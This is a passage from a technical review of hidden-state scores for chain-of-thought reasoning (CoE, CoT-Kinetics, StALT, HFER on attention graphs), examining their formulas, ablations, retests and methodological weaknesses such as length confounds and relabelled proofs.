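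$$\frac{\sqrt{\|v\|^2\|a\|^2 - (v\cdot a)^2}}{\|v\|^3},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is zero when the acceleration points along the velocity, so speeding up in a straight line doesn't count. For the path in the table, this gives curvatures of 1 and 0.354, while κ is 1 at both places. The second turn has a lower curvature because the state is moving faster there.

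The two quantities also scale differently. Doubling the size of a path halves its geometric curvature but doubles κ, although CoT-Kinetics cancels this effect by dividing by D. A result about "curvature" in one of these papers is therefore not evidence for or against the term of the same name in the other.

### The limits of the particle analogy

Bi and colleagues compare a token's hidden state to a particle and the layers to a force field. They describe the score as a principled model of the reasoning process, which sets it apart from earlier scores. The formula doesn't follow from mechanics, though the comparison is a reasonable source of ideas and may have suggested the change term.

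In mechanics, a force changes an object's velocity, and a moving object with no force on it keeps moving. A hidden state has no inertia because each layer changes its position directly. If a layer adds nothing, the state stays where it is. The layers also act on individual tokens, not on the averaged state, which is computed afterwards.

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. CoT-Kinetics has no mass term and doesn't square the distances, though squaring them can change the ranking. Suppose two trajectories have the same endpoint distance. The first has movements of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the second has three movements of 1.1. The second has the larger sum of movements (3.3 against 3.0), but the first has the larger sum of squares (4.5 against 3.63).

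Mechanics gives no reason for adding speed to acceleration either, because their relative size depends on the unit of time. If each layer counted as half a unit of time, every speed would double and every acceleration would quadruple. The score weights τ and κ equally, but other weights would fit the analogy just as well.

The entropy term represents a barrier that the particle has to overcome, but the output head computes entropy from the last hidden state, after the movement is over. Subtracting it gives the analogue of the Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential energy, rather than of a mechanical system's total energy, which is kinetic plus potential energy. Physicists add up the Lagrangian over time to obtain the action, from which they can derive an object's path. Bi and colleagues call their components "semantic action", but they derive no path, force law or conserved quantity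 from it.

The score may still be good, but the physics does not support it, so the evidence for it has to come from how well it ranks answers.

### Does it measure sound reasoning?

Bi and colleagues argue that confidence in an answer should be low when the reasoning behind it is poor, even if the answer is right. They present their good results at predicting right answers as confirmation that the CoT-Kinetics energy reflects how sound the reasoning is.

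The labels in CoT-Kinetics cover only final answers, so a score that detected soundness perfectly would not get the best possible result on the paper's test. Suppose a model gives ten answers: six right with sound reasoning, two right despite flawed reasoning, and two wrong because of flawed reasoning. A perfect soundness score ranks the six sound traces above the four flawed ones, which it leaves in no particular order. Of the 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it ranks the right answer higher in the 12 that involve a sound trace and in about half of the other four, for an AUROC of about 87.5%.

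A score based only on whether the answer is right would get 100% on this test. So when CoT-Kinetics beats another score, we can't tell whether it is better at detecting sound reasoning or at detecting right answers, including those reached by luck.

To test this directly, one would take only the right answers, have someone mark which rest on sound reasoning, and check whether those have higher energies. Bi and colleagues do not report such a test. Their illustration of the problem includes a right answer with a flawed trace, but a single chosen example cannot establish how the score behaves in general.

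*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the claim about soundness, because it has a label for every step. Zhao and colleagues tested CoT-Kinetics on single steps written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its AUROC was between 53.6% and 60.8% on three datasets. Plain entropy was within one percentage point of it on each dataset. These results support the claim weakly at best. However, the test used short steps from an ordinary chat model, and Bi and colleagues designed the score for the complete traces of reasoning models.

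Bi and colleagues also write that the energy reflects the causal relationship between the reasoning and the answer, but the formula cannot measure this because it uses only the reasoning tokens. If a model gave two different answers after the same reasoning, both would get the same energy, so the score cannot detect an answer that contradicts the reasoning. Testing for a causal relationship would require changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

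Like CoE's values, the energy is not a probability. It has no upper limit and can be negative if γ is large. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats the outputs of both methods only as relative signals.

### What a replicator has to decide

The printed formula sums terms from i = 0 to i = L − 1, but some of these terms are undefined. The movement $\tau^0$ would need a state before layer 0, and both $\kappa^0$ and $\kappa^1$ would need a displacement before the first one. The natural fix is to start the movement terms at 1 and the change terms at 2, as in the table above. A program might instead treat the particle as starting from rest, which makes $\kappa^1$ equal to $\tau^1$.

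It is also unclear which layers the formula includes. Bi and colleagues number the transformer's layers from 1 to L, but their endpoint distance runs from state 0 to state L − 1. Taken literally, this leaves out the last layer. They may instead have renumbered the layers from 0, which would leave out the embedding layer. The choice affects both the sum and the divisor.

| Choice | Movement and change terms in the example |
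|---|---|
| All four states, skipping undefined terms | 1.712 |
| All four states, starting from rest | 2.028 |
| Without the first state | 1.527 |
| Without the last state | 1.527 |

The last two agree only because the example is symmetrical. In a real model, the first and last layers can behave quite differently.

The entropy term is less fully defined. Bi and colleagues collect an entropy value for every generated token, but the formula contains a single $\mathcal{H}(p)$, with no rule for combining them. An average over the reasoning tokens seems most likely. With a sum, 1,000 tokens with an entropy of 0.3 each would give 300 instead of 0.3, and the score would mostly penalise long traces.

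The paper gives no value for γ, which it describes only as a factor that brings entropy to the same magnitude as the movement and change terms. The choice of γ can change which trace ranks higher. Suppose the movement and change terms together come to 40 for one trace and 42 for another, with entropies of 0.3 and 0.5. The second trace has the higher energy when γ is below 10, and the first when γ is above 10. A value that suits one model may also not suit another, because the tested models have between 28 and 80 layers. The movement and change terms are summed over layers, so they will often be larger in deeper models, while the entropy term doesn't grow with depth.

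For models without reasoning markers, it is also unclear where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. A similar problem occurs when a trace reaches the token limit before the closing marker.

### Retests by other groups

The Munich Center for Machine Learning's publication page lists the work by Bi and colleagues as a May 2025 preprint and does not link to any code. Other groups have still included the score in their comparisons. Their results are useful but not exact replications, because each group had to settle the questions above itself.

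Jiang and colleagues tested CoT-Kinetics on four models and six datasets, with ten sampled answers per question. The AUROC was below 50% in six of the 24 model-dataset combinations. Two of these involved a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so the use of ordinary chat models cannot explain all six.

Two combinations also appear in the original paper, both with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On GSM8K, Bi and colleagues report an AUROC of 68.1% and Jiang and colleagues report 61.9%. On TheoremQA, Bi and colleagues report 60.6% and Jiang and colleagues report 67.4%. These differences of six or seven points, in opposite directions, could come from the sampling of answers, the choice of questions or the implementation.

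Five of the retest's 24 false positive rates for CoT-Kinetics are exactly 85.00%, across three models and four datasets. Real measurements would rarely match exactly this often, so these figures may be rounded or come from a coarse calculation. I would put more weight on the below-chance results if another group reproduced them with published code and a stated value of γ.

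## Scores built from change between tokens

CoE and CoT-Kinetics average the hidden states of all tokens before measuring movement, so they lose the order of those states. Suppose a trace has four equal parts whose average states at some layer lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. In a second trace, the model skips a step and then goes back to fill it in, so the states lie at 0, 2, 1 and 3. Both traces average 1.5. If their averages also match at every other layer, they get the same CoE score, although the states move 3 units over the first trace and 5 over the second.

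Hesitation and backtracking therefore affect these scores only if they also change the average. Three later methods keep more of the token order. *Tracing the Traces* follows the trace in blocks of 500 tokens. StALT, by Furuya and Tanimura, compares each token with the one before it. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) compares tokens that attend to each other, however far apart they are in the text.

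### Net, cumulative and aligned change

*Tracing the Traces* cuts the reasoning trace into N segments of 500 tokens and averages the hidden states within each one. Write $\tilde h_l^{(n)}$ for the average of segment n at layer l. The paper then defines

$$u_l = \tilde h_l^{(N)} - \tilde h_l^{(1)}, \qquad v_l^{(n)} = \tilde h_l^{(n)} - \tilde h_l^{(n-1)}.$$

The drift $u_l$ runs from the first segment to the last, and each update $v_l^{(n)}$ runs from one segment to the next. They give three signals, each averaged over the L layers:

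$$\text{Net Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \frac{\|u_l\|}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \sum_{n=2}^{N} \|v_l^{(n)}\|,$$

$$\text{Aligned Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \cos(v_l^{(n)}, u_l).$$

The cosine is 1 when an update points the same way as the drift, 0 when it is at right angles to it and −1 when it points the opposite way. The two traces from the opening example give these values at one layer:

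| Segment states | Net Change | Cumulative Change | Aligned Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.33 |

Net Change uses only the first and last segments, so it does not measure any detour between them. In the experiments, correct answers tended to have higher Net and Aligned Change and lower Cumulative Change, as if the hidden states had moved further from their starting point by a more direct path.

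Averaging over each segment hides changes much shorter than the segment, such as a correction that takes 50 tokens. Answers averaged at least 5,000 tokens in every dataset, so 500-token segments give about ten or more data points for a typical trace. Segments of 300 tokens gave similar results.

All three signals also depend on the length of the trace. Net Change divides by the number of segments, and Cumulative Change adds up more updates when there are more segments. Aligned Change falls with length even if the segment states scatter at random around a fixed point and the trace makes no progress. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the first and last updates then have a cosine of about 0.5 with the drift, because each shares an endpoint with it, and the other updates have a cosine near 0. For N segments, Aligned Change is therefore about 1/(N−1), which is 0.11 for 10 segments and 0.03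 for 40. Short traces get better values on all three signals even when the direction of movement carries no information. Reasoning models often write less on problems they solve, so part of the signals' accuracy may come from length.

### Predicting answers and choosing among them

In the experiments, three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-14B) each answered every question five times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems) and 180 travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through 6 to 13 points).

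| Measure | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cumulative Change, sign reversed | 74% |
| Aligned Change | 73% |
| Net Change | 71% |
| Angle between layers | 67% |
| Distance between layers | 58% |
| Logit margin | 59% |
| Perplexity | 49% |
| Entropy | 44% |

The two measures between layers are the components of CoE, computed for each segment and then averaged. Their AUROC varied a lot between settings. For the distance, it ranged from 29.5% to 79.5%, while that of Cumulative Change never fell below 65%. The last three rows are computed from only the first token after a prompt for the final answer. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest outputs before the model converts them into probabilities.

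The figure for entropy is misleadingly low, because the paper seems to have counted high entropy as a sign of a correct answer. For Phi-4 on GPQA, entropy had an AUROC of 23.0% and a correlation with correctness of −0.32, so high entropy indicated wrong answers. Reversing the sign gives an AUROC of 77.0%, higher than any of the three trajectory signals in that setting (about 74% each). Across all settings, reversed entropy would average 56%, well below the trajectory signals.

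The detailed results also appear to contain copying errors. For Phi-4, Net and Aligned Change have identical AUROCs and correlations on both GPQA and AIME. Phi-4's eight correlations on the travelling-salesman problems match those of the DeepSeek model on AIME to within 0.001. The averages are probably roughly right, but the figures for Phi-4 need checking.

These AUROCs again pool answers to different questions, but the paper also tested the signals on repeated attempts at the same question. The system generates answers one at a time and accepts the first whose signal passes a threshold. If all five answers fail, it takes a majority vote. Compared with always voting over five answers, this method used 48% fewer tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

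The signals can be computed without labels, but *Tracing the Traces* used labels to choose the thresholds. It set aside 30% of the problems, tried many thresholds on them and kept those with the best accuracy. The largest gain, 14.1 points over majority voting for Qwen3 on AIME, is also uncertain because the two scores seem to cover different sets of problems. Majority voting scored 70.0%, which is 21 of 30 problems, while Cumulative Change scored 84.1%, which matches 53 correct answers over three test splits of 21 problems each. One problem changes a split's score by almost five points.

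Much of the saving may also have little to do with the signals. With Net Change, the DeepSeek model's system accepted an answer early on 99.4% of the travelling-salesman problems, after 1.43 attempts on average. Always accepting the first attempt, without using any signal, would save even more, but the comparison doesn't include this option. It does include choosing the shortest of five answers, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. Applying the same threshold procedure to token count would be a fairer test of length.

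### StALT: movement from each token to the next

StALT replaces the 500-token blocks with single tokens. At every layer, it measures how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next, and it gives most weight to the layers that change the current token most. Using the distances across tokens and across layers, $\Delta_{\text{time}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$, Furuya and Tanimura first compute a weight for each layer at each token:

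$$W[t,l] = \frac{\exp(\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l]/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\exp(\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]/\tau)}.$$

This function is called a softmax. The weights at each token add up to 1, and the temperature τ, normally set to 1, controls how strongly they favour the largest distance. For each token after the first, the weights combine the distances at all layers into one weighted movement, $m_t = \sum_l \Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l]\,W[t,l]$. StALT is the plain average of these movements:

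$$\text{StALT} = \frac{m_2 + m_3 + \dots + m_T}{T-1}.$$

With two tokens and two layers, there is only one move between tokens. The calculation might look like this:

| Layer | Distance from token 1 to token 2 | Distance from the layer below, token 2 | Weight | Weight × first distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.807 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.731 | 2.924 |
| StALT | | | | 3.731 |

An unweighted average would be 3.5. If all the hidden states were ten times as long, the distances across layers would be 10 and 20, layer 2 would get more than 99.9% of the weight, and StALT would be 40.0. With large distances, the softmax therefore puts almost all the weight on one layer. In Furuya and Tanimura's temperature sweep, using only the most active layer gave almost the same AUROC as the default. If that layer were the same for every token, StALT would be the average distance between neighbouring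 tokens at that layer.

Token order affects StALT only by determining which tokens are neighbours. A return to an earlier idea counts the same as a move to a new one if the distances are equal, so the score doesn't specifically measure backtracking.

Correct answers tend to have higher StALT but lower Cumulative Change. Both results can hold because the scores differ mainly in that StALT averages its movements and Cumulative Change adds them up. For example, a correct trace of 2,000 tokens that moves 12 units per token has a higher average than an incorrect trace of 5,000 tokens that moves 10 units per token, but a lower total (24,000 against 50,000). The two scores also measure movement on different scales, since most word-to-word change averages out within a 500-token segment.

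### The discovery analysis

Furuya and Tanimura based the formula on a comparison between Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They used questions from MMLU-Pro and the 472 mathematics problems in s1K-1.1 that have whole-number answers. They stretched every trace to the same length, averaged the distances at each layer and relative position, and subtracted the average for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones.

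In the heatmaps for Qwen3-0.6B, correct answers mostly showed more movement than incorrect ones, both across tokens and across layers, especially near the end. The difference between correct and incorrect answers appeared in many of the higher layers for movement across tokens, but in only a few for movement across layers. This is why StALT measures movement across tokens and uses movement across layers only to set the weights. The heatmaps for Llama were more even, with small differences between correct and incorrect answers.

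The contrast may appear late partly because of how the traces end. Generation stopped at 16,384 tokens, and a trace that stops in the middle of a calculation ends differently from one that concludes with an answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because StALT still had an AUROC of 69% for Qwen3-1.7B on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500 when computed from only the first quarter of the tokens, compared with 78% for the full trace.

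Furuya and Tanimura compared MMLU-Pro subjects using Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores for correct and incorrect answers divided by their typical spread. In the reasoning model, the gap was largest in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and much smaller in subjects such as history and law. In Llama, it was small in every subject. They conclude that the pattern reflects sustained reasoning and is weaker when a question mainly requires recall.

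The later tests of StALT on seven larger models give a more mixed picture. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

| Model | Reasoning model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, non-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | yes | 78% | 80% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 69% | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 74% | 77% | 70% |
| SmolLM3-3B | yes | 72% | 65% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 60% | 53% | 56% |
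| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | no | 54% | 52% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 56% | 56% | 48% |

If the scores in each group were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 80% would correspond to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between the group means, and 69% to about 0.7. The drop outside science and mathematics is therefore substantial for the Qwen3 models. Llama's AUROC drops by a similar amount. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC of token count falls from 78% to 69%, almost as much as that of StALT, so the difference between subjects may not be specific to hidden states.

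It is also hard to call StALT a general signature of reasoning because gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, scored no better than the two non-reasoning models on the science and mathematics questions. The pattern is clearest in the Qwen3 family, where Furuya and Tanimura first found it.

### Changing how much the model has to reason

Furuya and Tanimura then tried to raise and lower the amount of reasoning in one model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how StALT changed. They ran each condition five times on the 472 whole-number problems.

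StALT and accuracy both rose as reasoning increased, first from the base model to the tuned model with its thinking mode off, and then again with thinking on. The tuned model's output with thinking off was only slightly longer than the base model's, so length alone does not explain the first increase.

In the same comparison on GPQA Diamond, by contrast, StALT was highest with thinking off, although those answers were the shortest. Turning thinking on raised accuracy considerably and nearly tripled the length of the answers, but it lowered StALT to the base model's level. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the long traces contained many tokens spent on recalling facts and comparing options, which lowered the average. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Without that explanation, the experiment would count against the prediction that more reasoning raises StALT.

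To reduce the need for reasoning, Furuya and Tanimura added varying amounts of a solution by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, to the prompt. The prompt contained no solution, the first half of one, a full one, or a full one with the answer. Accuracy rose and output length fell with more help. Average StALT fell with half a solution but returned almost to its starting level with a full one. However, StALT declined both among correct answers and among incorrect answers. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the help replaced internal computation, and that the overall average recovered only because more answers were correct.

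The decline within both groups could appear even if StALT did not change for any problem. Suppose four problems have values of 6, 8, 10 and 12 with or without help. Unaided, the model solves the last two, so the correct answers average 11 and the incorrect ones 7. With help, it also solves the problem with a value of 8. The averages fall to 10 and 6, while the overall average stays at 9. This resembles the result for full solutions, but it doesn't explain the overall fall with half a solution. Comparing each problem with itself across the four conditions would show whether StALT declined for the same problems.

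In the last experiment, they fine-tuned the model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems it would later answer. Accuracy on those problems rose slightly while StALT fell steadily, which they interpret as a shift from reasoning towards memorised patterns. On GPQA Diamond, both StALT and accuracy fell. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and StALT does not correct for the length of the hidden-state vectors. If training made the vectors slightly shorter overall, StALT would fall without any change in how the model reasons. The comparison between the base and tuned models has the same problem. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off avoids this problem because the weights stay the same, but the results were opposite on the two datasets.

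The interventions support the claim that changing a model's prompt, mode or training can change its StALT, but they do not show that larger movements between tokens help the model reach right answers. Each intervention also changed the text, and usually its length, and any of these changes could have affected StALT. A more direct test would change the size of the movements while the model writes, keep the prompt and weights the same, and check whether accuracy changes. Furuya and Tanimura acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate a single causal mechanism.

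### Hidden states on the attention graph

StALT compares each token with its neighbour in the text, but a step in a proof may depend on a line written much earlier. Noël's method uses attention to choose which tokens to compare. At each layer, attention gives every token a set of weights over itself and the earlier tokens. Noël treats these weights as the strengths of links in a network and averages them over the two directions and over the parallel attention heads to get one matrix W per layer. Averaging over the directions discards which token came first.

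Noël computes several statistics from this network and uses the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) most often. It measures how much the hidden states vary between strongly linked tokens. Suppose first that each token's hidden state is a single number $x_i$. The roughness of these numbers on the network is

$$\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2 = x^\top (D-W)\,x,$$

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the total link strength of each token. Roughness is high when strongly linked tokens have very different values. The matrix D − W is called the graph Laplacian. Its eigenvectors are a set of basic patterns, from smoothest to roughest, into which any assignment of values to tokens can be split. They play the role that low and high notes play in a sound.

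For example, take four tokens with strong links of 0.3 between tokens 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, and weak links of 0.1 between tokens 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4. The four patterns are:

| Pattern | Roughness (eigenvalue) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.6 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.8 |

HFER is the share of the total energy (the sum of squares) in the rougher half of the patterns. The values (3, 3, 1, 1) are twice the first pattern plus the second, so their HFER is 0. The values (3, 1, 3, 1) are twice the first pattern plus the third. Their energy is 16 + 4 = 20, of which the third pattern contributes 4, so their HFER is 0.2. Both sets contain the same numbers, but in the second, the strongly linked tokens have different values. Real hidden states have thousands of components, so the method splits each component into these patterns and adds up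 the energies before taking the ratio.

Noël tested this on formal proofs from MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Noël gave the models finished proofs instead of having them write proofs. Valid proofs usually had a lower HFER. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the average was 0.170 for valid proofs and 0.333 for invalid ones.

### How Noël chose the layer and the threshold

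The classifier compares one statistic at one layer with one threshold. Noël calls it training-free, which is consistent with how the term is used for the other scores, but it is not label-free. Noël used labelled proofs to choose the statistic, layer, threshold and direction of the comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, there were 160 combinations of statistic and layer to choose from.

The reported accuracy depends a good deal on how strictly the test separates choosing from evaluating:

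| Procedure | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| Threshold tuned and tested on the same proofs | 85.9–95.6% |
| Statistic, layer and threshold chosen on separate folds | 82.8–85.9% |
| Threshold chosen on a validation set, tested once on new proofs | 73.6–83.5% |
| Threshold for Llama-3.1-8B applied to three other models | 48.9–52.4% |

Always answering "invalid" would be right about 57% of the time. Noël attributes the gap between the first two rows to calibration rather than overfitting, arguing that the classifier has only one parameter. But choosing the statistic, layer and direction also fits the classifier to the data. The last row shows that a new model needs new labels, and Noël estimates that about 50 examples are enough.

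Noël also compares HFER with supervised probes. Without labels, HFER had an AUROC of 92.3%, which is 94% of the best probe's 98.1%. The figure in the abstract is 98% "with zero labels", but that result is from the version calibrated on 50 labelled examples.

The reported values of another statistic, smoothness, do not match its published formula. Under that formula, smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, but the reported averages range from −0.144 to 1.012, so the code must compute something else. This matters because smoothness was the best statistic for two of the seven models.

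### The proofs that Noël relabelled

The labels are a more serious problem. When the method accepted a proof that Lean had rejected, Noël inspected the proof and often found that it was sound but had failed for a technical reason, such as a timeout or a missing library. He relabeled between 33 and 51 of these proofs per model as valid and based the main results on the new labels.

Lean can reject sound proofs, but the correction covered only disagreements where relabelling would favour the method. It also labelled 205 of the 454 proofs valid for Llama-3.2-1B and 187 of the same 454 valid for Qwen2.5-7B, although a proof's validity cannot depend on which model processes it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 39 relabelled proofs make up 8.6% of the data, so relabelling could account for 8.6 points of its 94.1% accuracy. In an audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 13.7% were incomplete attempts containing an admission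 of failure.

A second difficulty is that people wrote all 154 proofs originally labelled valid and models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so the method could have been detecting human writing. Noël tested this by comparing 16 model-written proofs that had been relabelled as valid with 16 faulty model-written proofs. One statistic separated the groups, but the method's own results had helped to select the 16 valid proofs.

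A better test damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or inserting wrong lemmas. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the average HFER from 0.331 to 0.378. The average for model-written invalid proofs was 0.450, so damaging the logic reproduced about two-fifths of the original gap. HFER seems to respond to errors in a proof, but authorship or other differences between the two sets may explain much of the main result.

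Noël also used HFER to choose among 16 attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems did not affect the comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen proof was correct for 34.2% of problems, compared with 29.8% when chosen by the probability of the text and 22.4% when chosen at random. This is some of the best evidence for the method, although the problems came from the same benchmark as the proofs used to develop it.

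The method has also prompted work on single steps. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) replaces the single threshold with a trained classifier that uses the statistics from every layer.

The signal was much weaker for ordinary written mathematics. On 227 solutions to MATH problems, processed by Llama-3.2-1B, the Fiedler value replaced HFER as the best statistic. It measures how well connected the attention network is and doesn't use the hidden states. The gap between valid and invalid solutions was 0.78 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 71% if the scores are normally distributed. The threshold classified 68.4% of a balanced sample of 106 solutions correctly. On all 227, its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for always choosing the more common label.

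## How pooling, layers, normalisation and weights change the scores

Computing CoE, CoT-Kinetics or StALT requires choosing which tokens to average over, which layers to include, what to divide by and how to weight the terms. These choices can change a score's AUROC by more than the gap between competing scores. For example, CoT-Kinetics loses its lead over CoE-R when both scores average over the same tokens.

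### Which tokens go into the average

Bi and colleagues tested three ways of pooling the hidden states before computing the CoT-Kinetics energy: averaging the reasoning tokens, taking only the last reasoning token, and averaging everything the model wrote, as CoE does. The table shows AUROCs on the GSM8K word problems for four of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, with CoE-R results from the same paper for comparison.

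| Model | Reasoning tokens | Last reasoning token | All output tokens | CoE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 77.28% | 71.54% | 70.53% | 74.17% |
| Qwen-7B | 76.32% | 71.94% | 70.90% | 70.95% |
| Llama-8B | 68.12% | 63.44% | 61.43% | 63.01% |
| Qwen-14B | 61.64% | 59.27% | 55.64% | 59.62% |

Including the answer tokens lowers CoT-Kinetics' score by between five and seven points, putting it below CoE-R on all four models. So on this dataset, the change and entropy terms did not improve on CoE-R unless the average also left out the answer. CoE-R might improve just as much with the same pooling, but Bi and colleagues do not report that test.

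The size of the drop is surprising, because the answer is often short compared with the reasoning and so contributes little to the new average. Its share could be larger on easy problems, where a model may reason briefly and then write out a full solution. A 200-token answer makes up 10% of the output after 1,800 tokens of reasoning, but 40% after 300. Averaging all the output therefore mixes reasoning and answer in proportions that depend on length, which could blur the score.

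Unlike CoT-Kinetics, StALT performs about as well with the answer tokens as without them. Furuya and Tanimura computed it for the full trace, the reasoning alone and the answer alone, using five reasoning models and five sets of questions. Leaving out the answer never changed the AUROC by more than two points. On GSM8K, the answer alone did almost as well as the full trace for the three Qwen3 models, at 81–83%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it reached only 55–63%, compared with 69–78% for the full trace. Answer tokens are therefore not harmful in general, and the drop in CoT-Kinetics may come from averaging vectors before measuring distances.

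Furuya and Tanimura also tested StALT on truncated traces. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 69% on the first quarter of the tokens, 73% on the first half and 74% on the full trace. This looks promising for early stopping, but the length of the first quarter is unknown until the trace is complete, so a cut after a fixed number of tokens, such as 500, would be a more realistic test.

### How averaging shrinks the vectors

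The average of several vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves unless they all point the same way. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. In general, with $z^t$ for the hidden state of token t and h for the average over T tokens,

$$\|h\|^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|z^t\|^2 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|z^t-h\|^2.$$

The second term is the spread of the vectors around their average, so more varied hidden states give a shorter average vector. The same applies to movement between two layers. CoE and CoT-Kinetics measure the length of the average movement, which can be much smaller than the average length of the individual tokens' movements.

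Averaging over tokens can make the score depend on text length. Suppose a layer moves every token by 1 unit in a shared direction and by 10 units in a separate direction for each token, unrelated to the others. The individual parts mostly cancel, leaving an average movement of about $\sqrt{1+100/T}$ for $T$ tokens. That is 1.41 for 100 tokens, 1.05 for 1,000 and 1.005 for 10,000. A 100-token answer therefore appears to move about a third further than a 1,000-token one, even though the layer treats each token in the same way.

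Dividing the score by the distance between the first and last states would remove the effect of answer length only if length changed both in the same proportion. Otherwise, short answers tend to get higher scores. Since models often write less on problems they solve, this could raise the AUROC even if the score measured nothing about the reasoning. Computing the score from the same number of randomly chosen tokens in every answer would be a simple way to check for this.

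Furuya and Tanimura's baselines happen to include both orders of calculation. One baseline measures the distance between layers for each token and then averages. The CoE scores average the vectors first. The AUROCs on MATH-500 are:

| Model | Distances first | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 29% | 29% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 41% | 72% | 71% |
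| gpt-oss-20b | 54% | 43% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34% | 73% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 68% | 64% |

For every model, the first measure and the CoE scores fall on opposite sides of 50%, so when one is higher for correct answers, the other is lower. The order of averaging may not be the only cause, because CoE also uses angles and may divide by the endpoint distance. Still, saying that correct answers "move more across layers" means little without specifying how to measure the movement.

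### Distance and angle in CoE

Wang and colleagues tested the two CoE features separately. These are the AUROCs for two of their models:

| Model and subject | CoE-R | CoE-C | Distance alone | Angle alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, mathematics | 72.54% | 73.08% | 74.50% | 71.69% |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning | 63.12% | 55.85% | 55.57% | 62.65% |
| Llama3-8B, knowledge | 64.20% | 62.45% | 61.79% | 63.91% |
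| Llama3-8B, understanding | 64.81% | 58.47% | 56.88% | 64.27% |
| Qwen2-7B, mathematics | 75.75% | 76.68% | 75.69% | 68.06% |
| Qwen2-7B, reasoning | 66.68% | 62.70% | 61.95% | 64.50% |
| Qwen2-7B, knowledge | 63.14% | 61.85% | 61.05% | 61.87% |
| Qwen2-7B, understanding | 71.92% | 70.87% | 70.98% | 69.52% |

CoE-C gives results close to those of distance alone, as its formula suggests. On Llama3-8B, CoE-R's results are within a point of those of angle alone, so much of the difference between CoE-C and CoE-R on that model may come from whether distance or angle dominates.

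Wang and colleagues write that the combination beat its components in 14 of 16 settings, including eight with two other models. That count must use the better of CoE-R and CoE-C in each setting, because CoE-R scored below distance alone in all four settings with Qwen1.5-7B. CoE-R beat both components in seven of the eight settings above, by 0.06 to 2.18 points, while CoE-C beat both in only one.

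A user without labels can't tell whether CoE-R or CoE-C will work better. CoE-C performs seven points worse than CoE-R with Llama3-8B on reasoning questions, but almost 39 points better with Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues reasonably recommend CoE-C for its stability, but distance alone might provide much of that stability.

Llama2-7B is an exception. On its reading questions, distance alone had an AUROC of 46.55% and CoE-C had 55.49%. The angles may have helped, but the normalisation might also differ, because the distance feature is divided by the endpoint distance and the printed CoE-C formula does not include this division. Testing distance with and without the division would separate the two explanations.

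### The entropy weight in CoT-Kinetics

Bi and colleagues tested six combinations of the three CoT-Kinetics terms on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They didn't include entropy by itself, but the AUROC for the full score matches the model's GSM8K result, so the entropy-only figure in the table comes from the GSM8K test.

| Terms | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Movement | 74.35% |
| Change of movement | 74.07% |
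| Movement and change | 75.23% |
| Entropy | 68.04% |
| Movement and entropy | 69.71% |
| Change and entropy | 70.11% |
| All three | 76.32% |

Movement alone comes within two points of the full score. The false positive rates in this ablation are all multiples of 1/165, which suggests that the model gave 165 wrong answers. With that many, the standard error of a single AUROC is almost two points. Comparing scores on the same answers is more precise, but the gains from the change term and from entropy are still small enough that the experiment needs to be repeated to confirm them.

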